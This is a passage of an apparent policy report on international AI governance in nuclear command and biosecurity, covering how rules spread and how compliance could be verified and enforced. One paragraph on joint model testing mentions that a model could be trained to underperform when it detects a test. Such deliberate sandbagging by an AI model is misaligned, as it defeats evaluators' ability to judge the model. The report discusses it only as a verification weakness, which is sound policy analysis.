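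A rule made by a few states can spread by four routes. The simplest is open endorsement, in which those states publish a text and invite any government to sign. The second is market access, in which other countries or companies adopt the rule because they want to do business with the states that made it. A government may also copy the rule into its national law without joining anything. Finally, the UN can adopt the rule, either through the General Assembly, which makes recommendations, or through the Security Council, which can give orders.

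Market access could help spread rules more in biology than in nuclear command, where rivals do not trade. Under the American policy of November 2026, a foreign DNA company that wants orders from federally funded laboratories would have to screen them, whatever its own government thinks. But the company could screen only its American orders.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year, seven exporters of nuclear technology (Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany) began meeting privately in London to agree on conditions for their sales. Their Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) now has 48 members, including Russia and, since 2004, China. None of the four nuclear-armed states outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation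 Treaty (NPT) belongs to the NSG.

Like the Australia Group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group works through common lists and national export licences. At first its members required inspections only of what they sold. In 1992, after inspectors discovered how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq had bought for a secret weapons programme, the members added such equipment to their lists. They also agreed to supply reactors and fuel only to countries that opened all their nuclear activities to inspection, though they exempted the five recognised nuclear powers. The NPT's members endorsed this condition in 1995, and in 2006 the Security Council used the group's lists to define what every UN member was barred from selling to North Korea or Iran.

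The group probably made weapons programmes slower and more expensive, though nobody can measure by how much. It did not stop the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, who bought parts from companies in member countries and later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The rules also spread slowly. China stayed outside the group for 29 years and, by most accounts, helped Pakistan build its bomb during that time.

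In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its 1992 condition that buyers accept international safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. The United States pressed for the exemption because it wanted to trade with India, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted before agreeing. In return for access to the suppliers' market, India promised to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and bring its export rules into line with the group's. It thus adopted the group's export rules without becoming a member. Pakistan demanded the same treatment but did not get it. China went on selling reactors to Pakistan, claiming that a deal made before it joined the group covered them, and has since blocked India's membership because India has not signed the NPT. Critics can therefore cite the exemption as proof that powerful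 states loosen their rules for friends, while supporters can say that it brought a nuclear-armed state partly under the group's rules.

### Searching ships and legislating for everyone

In December 2002 Spanish forces stopped a ship carrying hidden North Korean missiles to Yemen. The United States let it continue because no law prohibited the delivery. Five months later President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI). Its 11 founders were Australia, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. They promised to search ships and aircraft suspected of carrying nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles or related goods, as far as existing law allowed.

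The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) has no treaty, headquarters or staff, and a state joins by endorsing a statement of principles. More than 100 have done so. Russia joined in 2004, but China, India, Indonesia, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan stayed out. Because these include some of the most likely senders and receivers, the number of endorsers is a poor measure of how many shipments the PSI can stop. The United States' boarding agreements with 11 states are more useful. They let it ask for quick permission to board ships under those states' flags. Three of the 11, Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, flag a large share of the world's merchant fleet.

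The PSI's best-known success is the interception of the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts from Khan's network to Libya. German and Italian authorities diverted the ship in October 2003, and Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later. American officials credited the PSI, but others who knew the case said the interception was a separate intelligence operation that would have happened anyway.

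The Security Council went much further on 28 April 2004, when its 15 members unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. It obliges every state to prohibit private groups from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials and exports that could help them do so. India, which was not on the Council, objected to the Council using its powers to legislate for all states. China, a Council member, had a reference to interdiction removed from the draft, so the resolution extended export controls to every country but not the PSI's searches.

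More than 180 states have since reported to the Council on their measures. But states can report laws that nobody enforces, and many poorer countries have few officials who could recognise suspicious laboratory equipment. Even so, the resolution is the most direct precedent for the biological risk of AI. It already applies to a terrorist who uses a chatbot, and its definition of related materials includes technology covered by "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements". If the Australia Group added a biological design tool to its lists, members could argue that every state should control it. States outside the group could answer that they never agreed to follow its lists.

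In these three cases, the states that wrote the rules mostly restricted others. The nuclear powers in the Nuclear Suppliers Group kept their own arsenals, and Resolution 1540 is about non-state groups. That gave Washington and Moscow, and later Beijing, a shared interest in spreading the rules. A rule on AI in nuclear command would restrict the states that wrote it, so these cases are a better guide to how rules might spread for DNA screening than for warning systems.

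### A clause that came and went

The United States launched its Political Declaration on the Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, recount that few states endorsed the first version, which contained a clause on AI in nuclear command. Some governments thought the clause made nuclear weapons look legitimate. The United States removed it and relaunched the declaration that November. By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, not including China or Russia.

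The declaration sets out ten principles for military AI. In March 2024 its endorsers met in Washington and formed working groups on testing, on training and documentation, and on legal review and supervision by senior officials. Most such texts receive less follow-up, but none of this work concerned nuclear weapons, because the clause on them had been removed.

The clause repeated the P3's 2022 promise and reappeared in the document of a military AI summit in Seoul in September 2024. That document, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, calls human control over nuclear use "especially crucial", but adds that this is "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". This wording probably reassured governments that shared the objection that had defeated the clause a year earlier.

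Three months later the summit's founders, the Netherlands and South Korea, took a resolution based on the Seoul document to the General Assembly. According to Palayer and Bruun, the resolution left out weapons of mass destruction. The P3's wording did reach the Assembly in 2025, but in the preamble of Mexico's resolution, which all three states opposed.

### Three summits on military AI

The Seoul meeting was the second of three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM.

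| Text | Attendance | Endorsements | Nuclear weapons | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Not a summit | 58 by end of 2024 | Clause removed | Author | No | No |
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 80 countries | About 60 | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes | Not invited |
| Seoul, 2024 | 96 countries | 63 | Human control "especially crucial" | Yes | No | Not invited |
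| A Coruña, 2026 | 85 countries | 35 on the day, later 45 | Not mentioned | No | No | No |

Sources differ on how many endorsements the summit in The Hague received. In *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, the Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra (2023), claimed more than 60, whereas Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57 states a month later. Reports from the time, including South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, name China as a signatory, although a later Reuters story implied that it had not signed. Even then, China recommended that states work through the UN.

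Lee's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military* counted 96 governments at the Seoul summit. China did not sign the blueprint. India and Israel also declined, according to Palayer and Bruun. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024) linked China's refusal to its reluctance to make official commitments about AI and nuclear decisions. Yet two months after the summit, Xi Jinping accepted the Lima sentence. It was narrower than the Seoul text, which had 20 recommendations, and China had negotiated it with one equal rather than being asked to sign it. Either difference could explain why China accepted it.

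Because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the organisers did not invite it to Seoul. That autumn, Russia voted against the Dutch and Korean resolution at the UN, complaining, among other things, that the resolution reflected the views of a non-inclusive group of states. The complaint was self-serving, but it was accurate because the organisers had excluded Russia.

### Why fewer states signed in 2026

RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) blames three developments between the Seoul and Coruña summits: a delay of several months, worse relations between the United States and China, and a quarrel between Washington and Europe over Greenland. Delegates quoted in The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* also mentioned uncertainty about transatlantic ties. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments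 want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while adversaries move fast. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

The recent quarrels do not explain China's absence, since it had already declined in 2024. The other states missing from the list of endorsers in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) include Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland and Slovakia. All six had co-sponsored the second Dutch and Korean resolution at the UN, which the Assembly adopted two months before the summit, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. They were therefore still interested in the subject and willing to support a text that Washington opposed. But the resolution only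 arranged talks, while the summit document listed things for armed forces to do. This pattern fits Afina's explanation better than the diplomatic ones, although the dispute over Greenland did worsen in those two months and some of the six may have been slow to sign.

RSIS rejects the idea that the UN process drew support away from the summits, because the same two countries sponsored both. This shows that the two countries didn't mean them to compete, but a foreign ministry with few staff might still regard its vote at the UN as enough.

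RSIS also finds it unsurprising that the 2026 document omits human control of nuclear weapons, since nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on their arsenals. That reluctance explains why governments ignored the recommendation for a legally binding agreement on the subject, made by an expert commission set up after the first summit. It is less clear why they also dropped the non-binding sentence from Seoul, which the nuclear powers among its signatories had accepted.

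### Signatures and conduct

At most four of the 63 states that endorsed the Seoul document have nuclear weapons, because China, India and Israel declined and neither Russia nor North Korea took part. Three of those four, the P3 (France, the United Kingdom and the United States), had made the same promise two years earlier. The other states that endorsed it had no nuclear command system to change.

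Of the 45 states on the A Coruña list, three have nuclear weapons (France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom) and 24 are in NATO. Computing power is one rough measure of a state's relevance to military AI in general. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, cite a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. That leaves at most about a tenth for all 45 endorsers together.

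The 2026 REAIM document is nevertheless the most useful of the three for changing what armies do. It recommends testing each system for its intended use, keeping records that investigators can follow after an accident, and considering arrangements for communication in a crisis. It also suggests that each government name an official responsible for military AI. But governments are free to decide what is appropriate, and they do not have to report what they have done. A count of the states that have named such an official or changed their procurement rules would be better evidence of influence than the number of signatures, but nobody has published one.

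American policy shows that a state's support for such rules can end when its government changes. Under Joe Biden, the United States wrote the Political Declaration and endorsed the first two summit documents. Under Donald Trump, it declined to endorse the third and voted against the 2025 UN resolution. Tanner and colleagues report that in June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The order removes one outside check on how the armed forces apply the ten principles, though it does not itself breach any of them. The Assembly's votes for the Dutch and Korean resolutions rose from 159 in 2024 to 167 in 2025, even as the United States, the country with the most advanced military AI, withdrew its support.

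### Two new clubs

Critics who predicted rival blocs can cite two organisations. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China proposed. The United States leads Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things AI needs. It had 24 signatories after a June summit.

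So far the two blocs' tasks differ more than their rules conflict. Neither has set a standard for nuclear command or for biological models, and countries can have ties to several blocs. Brazil, for example, joined the Chinese organisation after co-sponsoring the Dutch and Korean resolution. The danger is that each bloc will later add security rules and treat the other's as hostile. A developer in one bloc might then have to pass a test for dangerous biology that the other did not recognise, and scientists who found a flaw in a model might be unable to share it with the other bloc.

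### Rules from allies and rules from rivals

Groups of like-minded states have collected more signatures, but rules agreed between rivals have more often reached the states whose conduct matters. The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) and the documents from the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits spread quickly through open endorsement, and Russia's decision to join the PSI shows that such texts can sometimes attract rivals. The Soviet Union and the United States were among the founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and China eventually joined. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 bound all states because the five permanent members, including rivals, agreed not to veto it.

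Fewer states have endorsed the Lima wording on human control than the Seoul wording, but India, one of the states that later expressed the same principle as Lima, has nuclear weapons and had refused to sign in Seoul. This is only one case, and it concerns the narrower promise. Rules agreed between rivals may spread easily partly because they require less.

If Russia or China accepted the P3's wider wording, that would be strong evidence for starting with allies, because the rule would have reached an adversary without being weakened first. If Russia and Pakistan adopted the Lima sentence but still rejected the P3's, that would support starting with rivals. The critics would be right if each text won support only from states friendly to those that wrote it. Universalists would be most encouraged if a nuclear power that had refused every text from a smaller group changed its policy after an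 Assembly vote.

In biology, many countries outside the Australia Group have already copied its lists. DNA screening will be the next test of whether allied rules spread. The need for access to the American market may lead Chinese manufacturers to screen orders from American laboratories, but the rule will have spread beyond that market only if they screen orders from everyone else as well.

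## How compliance could be checked

If a Chinese company promises to screen every DNA order, or Russia one day promises that a person will always decide on nuclear use, other governments will have to judge whether to believe the promise. Verification, which means checking that others keep an agreement, has worked well for missiles and badly for biological weapons. For AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), it hardly exists. Saltini (2025) notes in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* that even if all five recognised nuclear powers promised human control, there would be "no simple way to verify this".

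### Why missiles are easier to check than software

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, each government had to report its warheads, missiles and launchers within 45 days of the treaty taking effect and update the figures every six months. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* reports that Russia declared 1,474 deployed warheads and 526 deployed missiles and bombers in March 2022.

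Inspectors then checked these declarations. Each country could make 18 visits a year, and both used all 18 in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* reports a total of 328 visits by early 2021. At a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile at random and count its warheads. The hosts could cover each warhead, so the inspectors learned the number without seeing the design.

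Suppose, as an invented example, that one side had secretly loaded extra warheads onto one missile in ten. If inspectors chose ten missiles at random over a year, their chance of finding at least one violation would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, and about 88 per cent after two years. Changing a missile's load takes a crew and heavy equipment, and the treaty barred both sides from interfering with the satellites that watched the bases between visits.

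No part of this method works well for software. The same computers in a bunker could run a rule-based program from the 1980s or a neural network, and neither a satellite nor a visitor could see the difference. Engineers could replace one with the other as soon as the inspectors left. Random sampling helps much less, because a single computer in the right place may be enough to break the rule.

Cryptography solves part of the problem. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file, and changing a single character of the file changes the hash. A state could give its rival the hash of an approved program and later show that the program it was running still had the same hash, without revealing the code. But the rival would not know what the program did, every routine repair would change the hash, and the state under inspection would own the computer that reported it.

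Inspectors with full access to a deep-learning model would still be unsure how it would behave in a crisis. Saltini writes that no current technique makes large models interpretable without some loss of performance. Two rivals could agree to use only simpler models that inspectors can understand, but each would worry that the other was secretly using one that performed better.

### Six options for nuclear command

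The easiest option is for each state to declare where it uses AI and where it does not. So far officials have made only partial statements. In December 2024 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's land-based missile forces, said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025). The British Ministry of Defence told Parliament in 2025 that it was researching the risks of AI in sensitive applications. Neither statement lists the functions that use AI. Full lists have been proposed, but no nuclear power has provided one.

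Such a list would give rivals something to compare with later evidence. New START's inspectors likewise began with declared numbers. The list would also show an attacker which systems to feed false data. A state could cheat by omitting a system, or by moving the software into an intelligence unit that supplies the command system without formally belonging to it.

A declaration is also hard to interpret if the two sides use words differently. Su and colleagues found that in China "NC3" refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems, while the American term covers infrastructure for everything from detecting an attack to managing forces. A joint promise to keep AI out of NC3 would therefore restrict the United States more broadly than China. In the talks on autonomous weapons, Russia has called any notion of "meaningful" human control inappropriate, and the United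 States prefers the term "human judgement".

Shared definitions of these terms are also still a proposal, but they would require states to disclose almost nothing. They would not show whether anyone was cheating, though they would make a violation harder to deny once it was discovered. A state could still build something just outside the wording, such as a statistical model that it described as a filter.

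Observers at military exercises would learn more about how people use the machines. European governments have long invited foreign observers to large conventional exercises under the Vienna Document. The closest nuclear precedent dates from the end of 1999, when governments feared that computers would fail as the year changed to 2000. Russian and American officers watched missile-launch information together at an air force base in Colorado so that neither side would mistake a software fault for an attack. In June 2000 the Russian and American presidents agreed to set up a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened.

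Nuclear rivals do not observe each other's handling of AI-generated warnings, but they could adapt this precedent. Observers might watch officers respond to a simulated attack and see whether anyone questioned the AI's warning. The host would reveal how quickly its officers work and whom they call, which would help an enemy plan a strike. It could also script the officers' responses. Observers would learn more if they chose when to introduce a false warning, but they still could not tell whether the same software ran on other days.

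Exchanging test methods could make a rival's systems safer even if it did not prove that the rival had kept a promise. Su and colleagues propose common frameworks for assessing AI risks in nuclear forces. They compare this with earlier cooperation on permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from arming or launching a weapon without a code. Two governments might compare how they test a warning model for false alarms. Each would have reason to help, because each is safer if the other's sensors work.

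A useful exchange may require details that states are reluctant to share. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports Jeffrey Ding's finding that countries need close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust to share complex nuclear safety technology, because each risks exposing sensitive information. An enemy who saw a detailed test of a warning model would learn which inputs fool it. A state could also cheat by testing one model and installing another.

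Engineers might instead design the equipment so that inspectors could verify the human step. A sealed device between the planning system and the launch network could pass on an order only after someone entered a code. Inspectors would check the seal and the wiring without needing to read any software. Britain and Norway worked on a comparable problem from 2007. They developed an instrument that measured radiation from a container but displayed only whether the contents matched what the owner had declared, so inspectors could confirm the match without learning a weapon's design.

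No government has publicly demonstrated such a device for nuclear command. Inspecting one would expose some of the most secret wiring a state has, and the state could defeat it with a second cable that bypassed the device or with software that entered the code. Even if the state did not cheat, the device would prove only that someone had pressed the keys, not whether that person had the time or information to disagree with the machine.

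Intelligence is the only one of the six methods that rivals already use on each other without consent. Its publicly known record on automation is not encouraging. Perimeter, the Soviet system for ensuring retaliation, went into service in 1985, but the Western public learned of it only in 1993. Agencies can study budgets, contracts and job advertisements, which reveal more about an open society than a closed one. To examine the software, they would probably need an insider or a way into the network.

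Breaking into a nuclear power's command network to check compliance would conflict with the Stockholm Initiative's request that nuclear powers not interfere with each other's command systems. The state that was hacked would also find it hard to tell whether the intruder meant to spy or to sabotage. Even for missiles, intelligence worked best alongside a treaty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that New START's data exchanges and notifications gave the United States information and context it could not get any other way.

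### Checking chips and data centres

Researchers have made more progress on agreements about how developers train and release large AI models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews and earlier research to examine how rivals might check compliance with such rules. Its example is a rule requiring developers to test how much new models help with weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unacceptable risk before wide release.

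An inspector would have two jobs. One is to confirm that the computing a state has declared was used as described, and the other is to make sure that it has no undeclared data centres. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the chip | The chip logs traces of its own work | A rival may not trust the manufacturer |
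| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors estimate the total computing done and rerun samples of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many staff know, and on their loyalty |
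| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies spy on the work | Hard for third parties to confirm |

The three layers that rely on people could begin soonest. Inspectors could probably overcome the lack of trust in the other layers only after much more research, because engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices. The report is a working paper and has not had formal peer review. Its conclusion that states could "eventually" verify compliance therefore describes a research programme more than available tools.

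The method covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals to regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, with thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training at the upper threshold would occupy 5,000 chips for about 58 days and draw several megawatts of power. At the lower threshold, a single server with eight chips would finish in less than four days, drawing about as much power as a few electric ovens.

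A rule on nuclear use concerns a model's place in the chain of command, which inspectors cannot determine by measuring electricity use. A missile-warning model in a bunker may need little more than a single server, and the same model could be legal in every other setting. An image-recognition model might sort crop photographs in one building and missile warnings in another, so an inspector who knew exactly how a state had trained it would still not know where the state used it.

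Whistleblowers and interviews do not depend on scale, but they would be hard to use in NC3. A state might let an engineer at an AI company speak to foreign inspectors, but it would probably treat an officer as a traitor for describing its nuclear command system to them.

Rules on biology fall in between. Inspectors might be able to check that a developer had tested a large general-purpose model before releasing it. But many specialised biological design tools need far less computation, and a threshold low enough to include them would also cover much ordinary research that nobody could monitor.

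### Checking models, DNA orders and laboratories

Allies already test some models together. Britain and the United States included biology in their joint tests of 2024, but the United States and China have no equivalent arrangement. Joint tests show what one version of a model can do under particular conditions. They also expose the test questions, and possibly a company's unreleased model. A developer could submit a less dangerous version than the one it planned to release, or train the model to do badly when it detected a test.

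Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes to a prompt can significantly alter an evaluation's result, and that Britain's AI institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. But failure is evidence of safety only if the model performed as well as it could on the test. Open-weight models are easier to check because any government can download and test them without permission, though it can do little about what it finds.

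Records of DNA orders would be better evidence of what someone was trying to make. The new American policy requires certified suppliers to keep them, but governments have no common system for comparing them across borders. Sharing the records might reveal a buyer who had split a dangerous sequence among suppliers in several countries, but it would also reveal what legitimate companies were working on. A buyer could avoid leaving such a record by using a desktop DNA machine or a supplier that kept none.

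The Swedish research institute SIPRI (2026) suggests using AI and distributed ledgers to oversee laboratories, control exports and improve reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). A distributed ledger is a shared record that no participant can alter without the others noticing. It would help to show that nobody had changed a DNA supplier's entry after an outbreak, but not that the entry was accurate when it was made.

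Laboratory visits have been tried less often than their importance might suggest, because the BWC gives nobody the right to inspect. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while a party to the convention. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note that the convention failed to detect the programme, which defectors exposed.

In September 1992 Britain, Russia and the United States agreed to visit each other's biological sites, beginning with civilian ones. It was a rare attempt by a small group that included rivals to check for biological weapons. Teams made several visits in 1993 and 1994, but the three governments never agreed on access to military sites, and the process lapsed. Since then, some BWC members have invited foreign experts into their laboratories, as France did in 2013, but states that volunteer for such visits are unlikely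 to be the ones hiding a weapons programme.

A visit can show whether a laboratory's equipment, staff and safety measures fit its stated purpose. But it may also expose commercial secrets, which was one of the American objections to the protocol that failed in 2001. Staff can clean equipment before visitors arrive, and the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon. AI adds another difficulty because a team can do much of its design work on a computer far from the laboratory.

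### What became of the American proposal

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The statement was surprising because the United States had opposed formal verification of the convention for more than two decades. The Carnegie Endowment called it a meaningful opportunity. NTI, which was already planning a pilot project on detecting signs of illicit biological work, also welcomed it.

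The administration did not explain how the system would work. It mentioned the system in a passage that took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a sceptical account by a long-time BWC observer, found no fact sheet or plan from the White House or State Department. The United States also submitted no working paper on the idea to the BWC working group that December.

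It held a lunchtime event in Geneva instead, on 15 December 2025. The convention's annual meeting opened and closed the same day because of Russian procedural objections, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). The event's official flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised a discussion of how AI could help with verification and enforcement. The main speaker was Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control.

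DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments complete their annual BWC declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect and investigate outbreaks, and screen DNA orders. These are sensible uses, but most would help a government manage risks at home, not show whether a rival had a secret programme. The Trench reports that DiNanno said AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but concludes that the uses the American speakers listed had little to do with verification. The speakers also sidestepped questions about how to ensure that such a system was reliable.

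CBW Events took DiNanno's attendance as a sign of high-level political interest. But at the August 2026 talks, the American delegation questioned wording on legally binding verification, which suggests that this interest had not become support for an inspection system.

If governments agreed to more checks, an AI program could still help by comparing a country's declarations with its scientific papers, equipment purchases and disease reports, and picking out inconsistencies for people to investigate. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that AI could improve how the convention's members compare information, but cannot create a verification regime they have not agreed to. Somebody would still need the right to visit any laboratory the program flagged.

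### How much an alarm proves

Every method of checking sometimes misses a violation and sometimes flags an honest state. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a state is cheating, and that a check detects 80 per cent of cheats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest states. In 1,000 such cases, the check would catch 80 of the 100 cheats and wrongly flag 45 of the 900 honest states. Of the 125 flagged states, 80 (64 per cent) would be cheating.

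The result depends heavily on the quality of the check and on how suspicious the government was to begin with:

| Case | Chance of cheating before the check | Cheats detected | False alarms | Chance of cheating after an alarm | Chance of cheating after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good check | 10% | 80% | 5% | 64% | 2% |
| Good check, trusted state | 1% | 80% | 5% | 14% | 0.2% |
| Good check, distrusted state | 30% | 80% | 5% | 87% | 8% |
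| Poor check | 10% | 30% | 20% | 14% | 9% |

Checks on NC3 software would probably resemble the bottom row for now. Whether or not an inspection raised an alarm, governments would mostly go on believing what they had believed before it, and they might have revealed secrets to each other for little benefit.

If an alarm has a 64 per cent chance of being correct, a government could reasonably act on it, but only in ways that it could reverse, because more than a third of such alarms would be false. Acting is justified if responding to a false alarm would do less than about 1.8 times (64 divided by 36) as much harm as ignoring a real violation. Asking for an explanation or another visit would do little harm, so it easily meets this condition. Abandoning the agreement often would not, since that might restart the competition that the agreement had stopped.

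As with missile warnings, a second check helps most if it does not share the first one's faults. A second alarm from an independent method of the same quality would raise the estimated chance of cheating from 64 to about 97 per cent, and a clean result would lower it to about 27 per cent. But if the second method repeated half of the first one's false alarms, a second alarm would raise the estimate only to about 74 per cent.

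False alarms also accumulate. If inspectors checked an honest state once a year with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the state would have about a 40 per cent chance of being wrongly accused at least once within ten years. An agreement therefore needs a way to resolve suspicions privately, especially between rivals whose leaders might find it hard to withdraw a public accusation.

Governments can avoid some of this uncertainty by making refusal to cooperate a violation in itself. In January 2023 the State Department found that Russia had violated New START by refusing inspections, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The department could no longer verify the number of Russian warheads precisely, but judged that Russia was probably still below the limit of 1,550 at the end of 2022. It could be certain of the refusal without knowing whether Russia had exceeded the limit. Baker and colleagues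 suggest that AI agreements could treat refusal the same way. A state that cancelled an agreed NC3 demonstration would then clearly be in violation, whatever software it used.

### Inspection in a small group

Compliance is easier to check in a small group when the main obstacle is secrecy. Two states can agree to show each other a procedure that neither would show to 191 governments, and they can write rules that fit their own equipment. New START's inspectors could count covered warheads because only two countries had to accept the covers. Allies can go further and compare test questions on biological weapons that they would never give to a large forum.

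When a group consists of two rivals, however, each most wants to keep its secrets from the other. Admitting only one foreign inspector does little to reassure a state if that inspector works for the country that might attack it. A larger group would add more people who could leak the information, but the most dangerous recipient would have it even in a group of two.

A small group also tends to lack a neutral judge. Under New START, the two countries inspected each other, and a commission of American and Russian officials settled disputes by consensus. Wasil and colleagues recount that by January 2023 the commission had not met since October 2021, which left the two countries without their usual forum for discussing the missing inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), by contrast, has its own inspectors, who report to a board of 35 countries. Outsiders give its findings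 more weight than one rival's accusation against another.

A few states can negotiate an agreement and ask a neutral body to check compliance, as the governments behind the 2015 Iran nuclear deal did with the IAEA. This could work for DNA suppliers. An international team, without seeing customers' names, might test whether companies catch dangerous orders. Checking nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would be much harder because a neutral inspector would have to learn secrets from both sides, and each might suspect the inspector of passing them on.

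Rivals could start with checks that do not require access to each other's software. China and the United States might each write a false-warning scenario for the other and watch the other's officers respond to it in a training room. They might agree in advance that cancelling a session counts as a breach. Each country would see whether the other had trained its officers to doubt a machine's warning, though the sessions would not reveal anything certain about the real warning systems.

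## What happens when a state breaks the agreement

If China cancelled one of those agreed training sessions, the United States would know that China had broken the agreement, but it would still have to decide what to do. No court or police force can make a nuclear power keep a promise. The other parties can only try to ensure that cheating does the offender more harm than good, by withdrawing something it values or by no longer restraining themselves.

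### Which penalties work on whom

| Penalty | Against a rival | Against an ally |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the breach | Works if the rival fears what the other side will build, but leaves both in more danger | Makes little sense, because allies do not threaten each other |
| Exclusion from the group | Weak, because the rival loses little it values | Strong if members share intelligence, technology or status |
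| Export controls | Strong only while the rival cannot buy or make a substitute | Strong, but they also hurt the group's own companies |
| Economic sanctions | Painful for a small economy, while a large one can retaliate | Strong, though governments rarely want to use them |
| Exposure | Weak, unless other countries change their behaviour as a result | Stronger, because voters, courts and journalists can take up the matter |

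Exclusion has a poor record against rivals. The G8 suspended Russia in 2014 after it annexed Crimea, but Russia kept the territory. Universal bodies have done no better. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended Syria's rights in 2021 for using chemical weapons, but Wasil and colleagues found the matter still largely unresolved in 2024, partly because Russia had protected Syria in the Security Council.

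A large rival can also retaliate against a penalty. On 23 July 2026 the EU sanctioned 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong over Russia's war. The next day China barred exports of dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses, to 14 European organisations, according to 24 часа's *Китай включи 14 субекта от Европейския съюз в списъка за експортен контрол* (2026).

Penalties work better on companies than on states, because companies can't retaliate and have customers to lose. The Brussels Times' *Russia's military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted* (2026) reports that the EU lifted its export restrictions on one organisation after it changed its conduct and gave "credible assurances" about trade with Russia. This is encouraging for biology, where most of the rules would apply to DNA suppliers and AI developers. Nuclear command offers no similar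 target, because the armed forces that run it answer only to their own government.

### How much the future has to matter

In the earlier worked example, both states cheated because they met only once. Suppose instead that they meet repeatedly. In each round, a state gets 3 units if both show restraint, 1 if both cheat and 5 if it cheats alone. Robert Axelrod made these payoffs famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Suppose too that once a state catches its partner cheating, it never shows restraint again.

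A state that cheats then gains 2 units in the first round, by getting 5 instead of 3, and loses 2 in every later round, by getting 1 instead of 3. If it values each round at d times the one before, the later losses are worth 2 × (d + d² + d³ + …), or 2d/(1 − d). These losses equal or exceed the gain when d is at least 0.5, so restraint holds if each side values the next round at least half as much as the present one.

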